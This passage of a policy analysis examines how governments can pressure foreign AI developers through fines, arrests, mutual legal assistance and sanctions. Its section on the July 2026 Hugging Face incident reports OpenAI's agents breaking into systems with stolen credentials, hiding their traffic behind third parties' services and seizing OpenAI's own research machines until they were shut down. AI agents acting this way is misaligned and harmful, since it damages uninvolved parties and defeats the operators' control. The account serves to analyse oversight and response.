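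X then came back briefly by sending its traffic through Cloudflare, Fastly and Edgeuno, companies that relay websites' data through their own servers. X said this was accidental. Moraes thought it was deliberate and set a fine of R$5 million a day, a hundred times the original rate (Oliveira, 2024, *Supreme Court Justice Moraes fines X almost US$1 million per day*). By the end of September X had blocked the accounts and named a representative. It still had to show that it had paid the fines, and it first sent the money to the wrong bank account, according to Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024). The court lifted the ban on 8 October, after 39 days and, by PPC Land's count, R$28.6 million in fines.

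The freeze on Starlink's accounts got the fines paid and may explain why Starlink agreed to block X. It doesn't seem to have persuaded X to meet the court's other demands, which were still unmet when the accounts reopened. X complied later that month, after several weeks without most of its Brazilian users and soon after the new fine. The block therefore probably mattered most, though the new fine may have sped up X's decision. The Supreme Court had similarly suspended the messaging app Telegram in 2022 for having no representative, and Telegram returned once it had named one, according to Congresso em Foco.

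X could meet Brazil's demands without changing anything important elsewhere, and it kept running in other countries throughout. A developer told to shut down an AI model worldwide would have to concede far more, and might well give up the Brazilian market to keep its others.

The case also had consequences for Moraes. The US Treasury sanctioned him personally in July 2025, accusing him of censorship, and lifted the sanctions that December.

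### Arrest and search in France

French prosecutors have pursued the people who run technology companies. In August 2024, police arrested Pavel Durov, Telegram's founder, when he landed at Le Bourget airport near Paris. According to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026), Telegram had been ignoring requests from French investigators while people traded child abuse material on its channels. Judges placed Durov under formal investigation, set bail at €5 million and barred him from leaving the country. They first let him travel abroad in March 2025.

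Within a month of the arrest, Telegram said it would give authorities with valid legal requests the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules. It had previously promised this only for terrorism suspects. By its own count, it met 14 American requests in the first nine months of 2024 and 900 over the whole year. Durov said that little had changed, and that European requests had risen because officials had started using the right channel. That may explain part of the increase, but the timing suggests that the arrest contributed a good deal to it.

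The same cybercrime unit is now investigating X and its chatbot, Grok, which Musk's company xAI develops. The case began with two complaints in January 2025 that people were using X's algorithm for foreign interference, according to the Paris prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2025). Prosecutors widened it that November, after Grok wrote posts in French questioning the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz, and again in January 2026, after users had Grok produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. X restricted the image tool on 14 January, but later tests found gaps in the restrictions, according to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026).

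On 3 February 2026 police searched X's Paris offices. According to the law firm DDG, they were looking for internal documents, material on Grok and technical information about how X moderates and ranks posts. The Parquet de Paris (2026) invited Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April and called employees as witnesses that week. Neither executive came. Emirates 24/7's *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X* reports that experts consulted by the prosecutors thought safeguards could have prevented Grok's images.

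On 6 May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, X and two xAI companies under formal investigation. The suspected offences include complicity in distributing child abuse images and the denial of crimes against humanity "facilitated" by Grok. If the executives do not appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same legal effect as placing them under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026).

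In late August Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime unit, was still calling for Musk to be charged. *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) cites unconfirmed reports that magistrates may try to treat X as a co-author of its users' offences, which might eventually allow France to block the platform.

Searching X's Paris office helped France learn more about the company, but there is little sign that the case has changed Grok. X restricted Grok's image tool before the search, while several governments were complaining about it. Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, doubts that Musk would have been arrested even if he had come. Telegram's head, Durov, is a French citizen, while Musk is an American whose government takes his side and has refused to help the inquiry. Musk can also avoid France. Arresting a company's head puts strong pressure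 on the company, but it requires that person to be in the country, and the Telegram case has given other executives a reason to stay away.

### The case against pressuring local staff

Companies may respond to this pressure by keeping no staff in the country. X closed its Brazilian office ten days after Moraes's order. Laws that require a local representative, like Brazil's and the EU's, are meant to prevent this, but a company that ignores other orders can ignore this requirement too. Brazil got X to appoint a representative again because it could block users' access until the company did. AI developers that sell to businesses probably have more reason than social networks to keep local staff, since their customers expect contracts and technical support.

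A more serious objection is that threatening local employees with jail makes hostages of people who may have had no say in the company's decision and no way to reverse it. France has been fairer in the X case, calling employees only as witnesses and seeking charges against the executives and companies. A state that does this may never reach the people responsible. But it can still pressure the company without jailing anyone, by fining it, freezing its money and blocking its service, and in Brazil these measures seem to have been enough.

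Governments can use the same methods for censorship. In September 2021 Russian officials threatened to prosecute local staff of Apple and Google, and both companies removed a voting app made by allies of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia had passed a law that summer requiring large foreign internet companies to open local offices. Requiring a company to have a local representative therefore gives a government more power over it, whether or not the government's orders are justified.

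Courts can limit the abuse by publishing their evidence and having other judges review an order quickly. In Brazil, a panel of judges ruled on the suspension of X within three days, but Moraes had kept the original orders to the company sealed. If an AI model hacked hospitals, a court could publish at least some of the technical evidence for outside experts to check. Critics would be harder to reassure in a case like the one against Grok, where prosecutors are pursuing child abuse images and illegal opinions together.

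## Asking the developer's home state for help

A foreign developer may have no staff, money or customers that other states can reach. Those states then have to ask the developer's home government for help. Before asking, they need to know who is running the system and from where.

### Finding out whom to ask

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July 2026, the company stopped them without learning whose they were. The agents used exposed login details and flaws in Hugging Face's software. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It had also analysed a log of more than 17,000 events within hours by running an open-weight AI model on its own computers. Hugging Face could tell from the log that an autonomous system had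 carried out the attack, but not which model was behind it, or even whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one.

The agents had sent their traffic through several outside services, according to OpenAI's later technical report. They relayed some of it through a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and some through public screenshot and text-sharing sites. They kept stolen credentials in someone else's account on another company's service, using login details they had found exposed online. Police following this trail from Hugging Face would first have reached people who had nothing to do with the attack. If those people and companies had been in different countries, the police might have needed a separate request for each country.

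OpenAI linked the Hugging Face incident to its own models only after one of its own alarms went off. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems, where agents were taking control of machines. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved to an outside storage account, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

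An operator with something to hide would not have made that second contact. Police might still have reached OpenAI through the server name, but a more careful attacker would not have left one.

The system kept running after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. OpenAI's agents were still attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, three days after the disclosure. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using that family of models by 23 July. It stopped running and training the main model on 25 July, then found one more version and shut that down on 29 July. Even a willing operator that controlled the servers needed nine days from the first link to the last shutdown. A government that had to ask another government to arrange this would probably wait longer.

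### How a request travels

Suppose Hugging Face had been a French company, and a prosecutor in Paris suspected an American operator that refused to answer questions. The prosecutor could use mutual legal assistance, a formal procedure in which one country asks another to gather evidence or seize property in a criminal case. A treaty between the two countries usually sets the terms.

The prosecutor writes a request that gives the facts, the suspected offence and the exact records wanted, and has it translated. It goes to the French central authority, the Ministry of Justice office that handles such requests, then to its American counterpart, the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs. Lawyers in Washington check it against the treaty and American law. If they approve it, a federal prosecutor applies to a court, which must find probable cause before ordering a company to hand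 over the contents of messages. The company searches its records, the American prosecutor checks what it produces, and the material goes back through both offices to Paris. An incomplete request goes back for correction, often needs a new translation, and then rejoins the queue.

The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *T-CY assessment report* (2014) found that countries normally took six to 24 months to answer each other's requests for help. Most governments had no statistics, so this range reflects officials' experience more than measurement. The committee represents the members of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on computer crime, and its members reported that requests were often incomplete or too broad, translations were slow and sometimes poor, and some countries accepted requests only through ministries or diplomats. Investigators gave up on many cases. Police forces shared information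 informally ten to fifty times as often as prosecutors used the formal procedure, but courts often cannot accept what the police obtain this way.

The European Commission put the average at ten months in 2018, when it proposed faster rules for the EU. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, published the newest evidence in July in their *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026). They received 63 responses from EU judicial authorities, covering the authorities' work in 2024. Asked for the three main problems with requests to countries outside the EU, 73% of respondents named the length of the procedure, compared with 38% for requests within the EU. In a separate question, 41% said they had asked a foreign provider for data that was no longer available. The responses show that delay is still the main complaint, but not whether a typical request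 takes less time than it did in 2014.

Lost data is a particular danger with AI agents. The ones that attacked Hugging Face worked from many short-lived computing environments. Unless somebody tells the companies involved to keep their records, those records may all be gone by the time a request arrives ten months later.

### Evidence instead of a shutdown

Even a request answered the same day might not stop a model, because the procedure exists to help with criminal cases. Somebody must have committed a crime, and the requested state can often insist that the conduct be a crime in both countries (dual criminality).

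An accident like OpenAI's makes it difficult to get this help. The Budapest Convention obliges its members to punish people who break into computers intentionally, and it is hard to say who intended this break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In the first days, police anywhere would have treated the case as ordinary hacking, and a foreign government would have had little reason to refuse help. Once OpenAI had explained what had happened, that government could have replied that a test had gone wrong and nobody had committed a crime. The Cybercrime Convention Committee urged governments in 2014 to apply dual criminality flexibly. That helps when two countries name the same offence differently, but not when one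 of them has no such offence.

A successful request produces evidence or a seizure. Under the Budapest Convention, one member can ask another to "search or similarly access, seize or similarly secure, and disclose" stored data. Police can often do this by copying a server and leaving it running, so the prosecutor gets the logs but the model stays online. They can also take the machines away or block access to the data on them, which can shut the model down as a side effect. Many treaties also let states ask each other to confiscate property used in a crime, which can have the same effect.

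In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a network of hacked computers that criminals used to spread other malicious software. German investigators had asked Ukraine for legal assistance, and a search of a suspected operator's home there helped them take control. The German investigation had begun in August 2018, almost two and a half years earlier. By November 2021, Emotet was back on new servers. An AI operator who had kept a copy of the weights elsewhere could recover in a similar way.

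The home state can also refuse. The Budapest Convention allows this if the state receiving the request considers that helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or "other essential interests". Courts can do little about a bad decision. In 2008 the International Court of Justice held that France had broken a treaty with Djibouti by not giving its reasons for refusing to hand over a case file, but it did not order France to hand over the file. If a developer's models help to run its country's defences, the government could plausibly claim that helping would harm its essential interests.

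### Faster ways to get data

Governments have tried to get round these delays, mainly by letting investigators go straight to the company that holds the data. Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let prosecutors and judges in most EU countries order a provider that serves EU customers to hand over or preserve a user's data, wherever the company stores it. The provider must have an office or representative in the EU to receive these orders. It has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation clearly covers email services and cloud companies, and probably also chatbot companies that store their users' conversations. It would not cover an operator that has no customers and runs a model only for its own attacks.

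An American company may still object to such an order, because US law generally forbids it to give the contents of messages directly to a foreign government. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lifts that ban for countries that have signed an agreement with the United States. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. Investigators can now take a British order in a serious criminal case directly to an American cloud company. This would help them against the ten engineers with rented servers, if the servers were American, but not against an American developer, because British orders may not target US citizens or companies.

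The Budapest Convention has more members, about 80 countries, but China and Russia are not among them. Each member has a 24-hour contact point that can give technical advice, help locate suspects and ask for data to be kept until a formal request arrives. In 2014 the Cybercrime Convention Committee thought these contact points played too small a part in formal requests. A newer protocol to the convention would speed up requests in emergencies, defined as situations with a serious and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. That would cover an attack on a hospital but probably not the theft of Hugging Face's source code.

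The protocol is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, and the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* page listed four in November 2026, out of 52 signatories. Once it is in force, countries will handle emergencies differently. Under Hungary's declaration, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*, emergency requests go to a police cooperation centre, with a simultaneous copy to the Prosecutor General. Europol and Eurojust note that the protocol sets no binding deadlines like the EU's.

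The UN Convention against Cybercrime could cover countries that have stayed out of the Budapest system. It would help members share evidence of serious crimes and give them another network of round-the-clock contacts. CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi* reports that 72 countries signed the convention on the first day, in October 2025. China was one of them, but the United States was not.

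The UN Convention against Cybercrime takes effect only after 40 states have become parties, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records that Azerbaijan ratified it in April 2026. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that governments failed in January to agree on rules for the members' meetings, mainly because they disagreed about the role of outside groups. The UN will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating an additional protocol. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees this as an opening for Russia to promote state control of information.

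| Route | Who takes part | What it delivers | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | EU countries except Denmark; providers that serve EU customers | User data, or an order to preserve it | 10 days; 8 hours in emergencies |
| CLOUD Act agreements | The US with Britain and with Australia | Data directly from companies, in serious cases | Each order sets its own deadline |
| Budapest contact points | About 80 countries | Preservation of data, advice, help in finding suspects | Open at all hours; no deadline for results |
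| Budapest emergency protocol | Four ratifications of the five it needs | Evidence when a life is at risk | No binding deadline |
| UN convention | 72 signatures on the first day; needs 40 parties | Evidence of serious crimes, contact points | Not yet in use |

None of these routes lets one state order the shutdown of a model in another, but they can still lead a company to cut off a criminal who is using a model it hosts. If police ask an AI company for the records of a customer who is attacking hospitals, the company learns about the attacks and will probably close the account. Police already have some reason to request such records. In Europol and Eurojust's survey, 8% of EU officers named AI platforms among the online services that mattered most to their investigations in 2024, up from none the year before. But if the operator is the attacker, asking it for records mostly warns it to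 move.

These direct routes also work only if the home state allows its companies to answer. In China, a 2018 law bars companies and individuals from giving evidence to foreign criminal investigators without official approval, so a foreign prosecutor has to go through the government.

### When the home state did not know

A home state that learns of a dangerous model can use its own law to stop the model, without waiting for a foreign prosecutor's case. The quickest way to get the state to act is to send it the evidence. The Budapest Convention lets one member send information to another unprompted, and the recipient can then open its own investigation. When the Cybercrime Convention Committee asked members how often they shared information this way, the United States answered "all the time", while France and Japan were among those that had rarely or never done so.

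The American government's response to Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how quickly a home state can act once it is worried. Perez recounts that in the same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. OpenAI did so under protest, although the government had only voluntary agreements to rely on. If another country had convinced American officials that one of these models threatened its hospitals, they could have used the same methods on its behalf.

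A state asking for this kind of help can also appeal to voluntary norms that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2015. Under one of them, a government should respond to appropriate requests to "mitigate" malicious cyber activity that comes from its territory and targets another country's critical infrastructure. Switching off a model would count as mitigation. But the norm is not binding, and the home state decides which requests are appropriate.

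A sensible government would therefore send two messages at the same time. The first would give the home state's cybersecurity or AI officials enough technical detail to check the claim and act on it. The second would go through the contact points and ask the home state to preserve the records for any later trial. The first may be hard to send, because the best evidence may come from intelligence work that the victim's government does not want to reveal.

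Even a cooperative home state may have no law suited to stopping an AI system, and may then have to depend on the developer's goodwill.

### When the home state backs the developer

A home state that wants the model to keep running already knows about it, so more evidence will not help much. It may see the model as a national asset, or it may tolerate a developer that harms only foreigners. Russia long took roughly the second approach to its ransomware gangs (criminals who lock victims' computers and demand payment). President Biden pressed President Putin about them in June and July 2021. In January 2022 Russia's security service announced that it had raided 14 members of a gang called REvil at the United States' request. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the cooperation collapsed. The case shows that a reluctant government can act when it wants something in return, but Russia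 took about half a year to do so, and its cooperation depended on its relations with the United States.

The United States and China have had a mutual legal assistance agreement since 2001, but either can refuse a request on grounds such as sovereignty or security. In September 2015, according to the White House's summary, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that each country would, within its own laws, cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrime and to "mitigate malicious cyber activity emanating from their territory". They also set up a regular dialogue and a hotline. Security companies saw less Chinese hacking of American businesses for a while, although the decline had started before the deal. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promises.

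The two governments have published less about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, none of the written statements released after the talks included that agreement.

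The evidence for the guardrails and the military commitment comes from statements by American officials. China's phrase about human control is on the record, but too general to show what either government would do about a particular model.

The incident channel would be most useful in a case like Hugging Face's, where a developer has lost control of its agents and may not know it. If a Chinese company's agents were attacking American hospitals by accident, a warning to Beijing could bring a shutdown within days, because China would have its own reasons to want one. If Beijing had approved the attack or valued the model too highly to lose it, it would learn from the warning only that Washington had noticed. The United States would then have to pressure the developer from outside or disrupt the servers without China's consent.

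## Financial sanctions

If the developer's home government won't act, another state can try to cut the developer off from money and suppliers. Its strongest tool is a blocking sanctions order, which freezes the developer's property and forbids anyone within the state's jurisdiction to deal with the developer. Banks, card companies and suppliers then drop the developer to avoid prosecution, but the order does not itself switch off any systems.

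### How a blocking order works

US financial sanctions are usually based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The President declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and can then block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The Act is of little use against a purely domestic developer. A 2015 executive order, since amended, already covers foreign hacking that has the "purpose or effect" of harming computers that support critical infrastructure, so the President would not need to declare a new emergency if a foreign model were breaking into American hospitals. Because "effect" is enough, the order might cover an accident like OpenAI's, which police could struggle to treat as a crime.

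To sanction a developer, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) collects evidence, consults other departments and adds the developer to a public list. It gives no warning, so that the developer can't move its money first. American banks must then freeze whatever they hold for the developer, and American companies must stop doing business with it. A deliberate breach can bring up to 20 years in prison. Banks check their customers against the list automatically, so they usually freeze accounts within a day or so. The sanctions also cover any company in which the developer owns a stake of 50% or more, whether or not OFAC has named it, as Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Intensifies Russia Sanctions in Response to Bucha Charges in Ukraine* explains.

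The European Union has had similar powers over cyberattacks since 2019, but all its member states must agree to each listing. It made its first listings in July 2020, about three years after some of the attacks. In Britain a minister can list someone alone, on reasonable grounds for suspicion. Since 2022 ministers have also been able to copy an American or EU listing for 56 days while officials build their own case.

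Governments can move much faster in a crisis. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, also develops the GigaChat family of AI models. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the U.S. Treasury (2022) told American banks to close the accounts through which Sberbank made dollar payments. On 6 April the Treasury blocked the bank completely. A temporary licence gave people until 13 April to wind up their dealings with it (Willkie, 2022).

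Payment companies may also drop a customer without being ordered to. In December 2010, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks within days of the site publishing American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks said it had lost 95% of its revenue, but its website stayed online.

### How Microsoft cut off an Indian refiner

Sanctions can also lead a supplier in one country to drop a customer in another, even when neither country has sanctioned that customer. On 18 July 2025 the EU listed Nayara Energy, an Indian company part-owned by the Russian oil firm Rosneft. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. Ten days later PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported that Microsoft had stopped serving it. Employees lost access to Outlook email and Teams, and Nayara said it could not reach its own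 data or use software it had already paid for. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara, but Microsoft's large EU subsidiaries must follow EU law.

Nayara sued in Delhi and turned to an Indian company, Rediff, for temporary email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Microsoft restored all services just before the hearing on 30 July. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* reports that the court closed the case, told Microsoft to deal with any further concerns and allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether an Indian court can make a company serve a customer under EU sanctions.

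Nayara also had to cut production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. A refinery can run for a while without Outlook, but an AI developer that rents its servers from Microsoft could lose its model the day Microsoft suspends service.

Nayara complained that Microsoft had set "a dangerous precedent for corporate overreach". There is little direct evidence of how much trust other customers lost, though Nayara was not the only one to look for a local supplier. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who then reportedly lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied cutting off the court itself. By that autumn the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software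 with a German product. An AI developer that expects sanctions can make the same change in advance, which leaves foreign governments with fewer suppliers they can pressure.

### AI developers under sanctions so far

By early December 2026 no government appeared to have blocked an AI developer because its model was dangerous. The United States had blocked at least two for other reasons. One was Sberbank, which it sanctioned over the war in Ukraine a year before the bank launched GigaChat. The other was Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a small company founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer.

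While working at Google, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of its confidential AI files. Zhisuan promoted software for speeding up machine learning, and IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that Ding advertised Zhisuan's ability to replicate Google's AI infrastructure in China. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, its investor MiraclePlus and three related entities. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the department used a 2023 law that requires sanctions for serious trade secret theft.

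OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists a freeze on all property of the MiraclePlus funds and a ban on all transactions with them except imports of goods. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) adds that people may wind down some existing business until 19 January 2027. The freeze took effect immediately, but more than two and a half years after Ding's arrest. By then a jury had convicted him, and a judge had dismissed the economic-espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal.

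The closest case to a harmful AI operation is probably the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow group that the US Treasury sanctioned in December 2024 for interfering in that year's American election. The Treasury said the group used generative AI to produce disinformation and kept its own server for this because foreign hosting companies would have blocked it. A sanctions listing has little effect on a group that has already planned for losing foreign suppliers.

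American officials have threatened larger developers, mainly over copying. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction foreign companies that stole from American models to build their own. Such sanctions would be the first aimed directly at Chinese model makers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). A House committee had already approved a bill against extracting the abilities of American models to train rivals. Ho (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports criticism that the bill's definition of extraction relies too much on breaches of companies' terms of service, and that officials could publicly name offenders on those companies' word. Neither the bill nor Bessent's threat would cover a dangerous model built without copying.

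Politics may also keep a large developer off a sanctions list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the administration was delaying even an Entity List entry for DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing. An entry would restrict exports to the company but not freeze its assets.

### The exemption for information

Congress exempted "informational materials" from the President's IEEPA powers in 1988 and widened the exemption in 1994. The President may not use the Act to restrict, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of publications, films, news feeds and similar materials in any format. The opinion in *Marland v. Trump*, a 2020 case about TikTok, cites a congressional report that shows Congress wanted the exemption to be broad.

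In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against two Chinese apps, the video service TikTok and the messaging service WeChat. His orders banned transactions with the companies but did not freeze their property. The Commerce Department then barred Americans from five kinds of business with TikTok, which would have closed the app in the United States, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020). Judge Carl Nichols halted the first of these bans in September and the rest in December. He compared TikTok to a news wire and called it "primarily a conduit" of informational materials, in a passage reprinted in Law Commentary's *Federal Judge Blocks TikTok Ban*.

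In *Marland*, Judge Wendy Beetlestone rejected the government's argument that it was only regulating dealings between businesses, because cutting off those dealings would have stopped Americans from exchanging videos on the app (ASIL, 2021). Hogan Lovells' *Court rulings reinforce limitations on sweeping executive orders based on IEEPA* notes that Nichols also refused to make an exception for cyber-espionage. A third judge, Laurel Beeler, blocked the WeChat ban on free-speech grounds, partly because many Chinese-speaking Americans had no real substitute for the app. All these rulings were preliminary, and President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021 before an appeals court settled the question. Congress later dealt with TikTok through a separate statute.

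The developer of a foreign chatbot could reasonably claim the exemption, since people mostly use chatbots to get text. The Treasury would probably reply that its sanctions regulations protect only material that already exists, whereas a chatbot generates each answer on request. IEEPA itself does not contain that condition, and judges who read the exemption as broadly as Nichols did might well ignore it. Beeler's reasoning would help the developer less, because users can easily switch to another chatbot.

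The exemption fits an API less well. Through an API, a customer's software sends requests to the model, and the replies may be commands that operate other machines. The Treasury could plausibly describe this as computing power sold under contract. If an agent used the API to break into a hospital's computers, it would be hard to call that importing information.

Published weights fit the exemption best, because the file is complete before anyone downloads it. The Treasury could argue that weights are more like a machine than a book, but Congress exempted information in any format. Americans can already download the weights of a blocked company's model, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, from Hugging Face, an American company. The model's page showed 1,308 downloads in the previous month. OFAC may have allowed this because of the exemption, or it may not have thought it worth pursuing.

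Even a successful claim would protect only the flow of information. The Treasury could probably still freeze the developer's bank account.

### Code that nobody owns

A second limit comes from *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency service that mixes many people's deposits so that outsiders can't tell whose money comes out. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 because North Korean hackers were using it to launder stolen funds. Several users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that OFAC had exceeded its powers (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions*).

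IEEPA allows the President to block "property". According to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024), the Fifth Circuit took this to mean something a person can own, use and keep others from using. More than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's power to change or delete the main Tornado Cash programs, so nobody could own them or keep others from using them. In a passage White quotes, the court added that the sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from retrieving their money. OFAC took Tornado Cash off its list in March 2025.

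The ruling binds federal courts in only three states. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that programs may still be open to sanctions if their developers can update them. The ruling would not protect a chatbot or an API, because the company that provides it owns or rents the servers, can change or stop the model at any time, and has customer contracts that count as property.

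Published weights are a harder case. As with Tornado Cash's smart contracts, the developer cannot change or recall the copies. But unlike those contracts, each copy is ordinary property, because it belongs to the person whose disk it is on. The Treasury would have to show that the sanctioned developer still has an interest in it. A licence that requires royalties would be some evidence of this, while one that permits any use would be very little. In 2022 OFAC said that Americans could still copy and publish Tornado Cash's open-source code.

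### Developers that earn and bank at home

A developer with customers, investors and suppliers abroad has a lot to lose from sanctions. In April 2018 the United States sanctioned the aluminium company Rusal and its Russian owner, Oleg Deripaska. Aluminium prices jumped, and the Treasury repeatedly extended the time customers had to wind down their contracts. It lifted the sanctions on Rusal the following January, after Deripaska gave up control. The Treasury could similarly offer to lift sanctions on an AI developer if it shut down its model.

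Sberbank needed a deal much less. Its profit fell by more than three-quarters in 2022, but because most of its customers are Russian, it recovered to a record of about 1.58 trillion roubles in 2024. When Visa and Mastercard left Russia in March 2022, Sberbank's existing cards kept working in Russian shops because a domestic network processed the payments.

The bank developed GigaChat entirely under these sanctions. Bryanski and Fabrichnaya report in *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states* that in June 2026 one of its executives was offering the model to countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia. In November the bank announced a model that can carry out long programming and cybersecurity tasks by itself, according to CNews' *В Сбербанке разработана универсальная агентная модель с навыками программиста* (2026). Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sberbank, says its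 models are about six months behind China's and twelve behind the best American ones. He blames this mainly on a lack of advanced chips (Feshchuk, 2026, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*). Access to chips therefore limits Sberbank more than money does.

Payment in other currencies also weakens financial sanctions. Dollar payments between two foreign banks usually pass through a bank in the United States, which must obey OFAC, but a yuan payment between two Chinese banks doesn't go through a US bank.

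Cryptocurrency can bypass banks, although OFAC lists the addresses of sanctioned wallets and some issuers of dollar-backed tokens can freeze them. OFAC sanctioned Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange popular with Russian criminals, in April 2022, but it kept operating for almost three years. In March 2025 police seized its websites and the token company Tether froze about $28 million. Its operators then moved customers to a new exchange. The ten engineers who take payment in cryptocurrency could do much the same, and OFAC would first have to identify them.

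### Secondary sanctions and laws against complying

The United States can make these workarounds riskier with secondary sanctions, which are penalties for foreigners who deal with a sanctioned target. In December 2023 it threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled important payments for Russia's war industry, and six months later it extended the threat to dealings with Sberbank. Many Chinese banks began delaying or refusing Russian payments within weeks of the first announcement. Other banks had less to lose from being cut off, such as China's Bank of Kunlun, which went on handling Iranian business for years after the Treasury barred it from the American financial system in 2012 for serving Iranian banks. If the Chinese government wanted to protect an AI developer, it could route the developer's payments through a bank like that.

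China has also made it risky to comply with foreign sanctions. Under rules from January 2021, its Commerce Ministry can forbid companies to follow foreign laws that improperly restrict Chinese trade with other countries. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed that June, bars organisations and individuals from helping to carry out "discriminatory" foreign measures against Chinese citizens or companies. Victims can sue violators in a Chinese court, and the government can deny visas to people who take part in such measures or freeze their assets in China. After the Zhisuan sanctions in October 2026, the Commerce Ministry promised "necessary measures" but did not say what they would be.

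If the United States blocked a large Chinese AI developer and threatened foreigners who kept serving it, a bank in Singapore with offices in New York and Shanghai could lose its access to dollars if it kept the developer's account and face a lawsuit in China if it closed it. Most banks would probably close the account to keep their access to dollars. After the United States sanctioned Hong Kong's leader, Carrie Lam, in 2020, she said she had to keep piles of cash at home because she had no bank account. Since China's 2021 law exposed banks to such lawsuits, they have had more reason to give a commercial excuse for closing an account than to admit they are complying with US sanctions.

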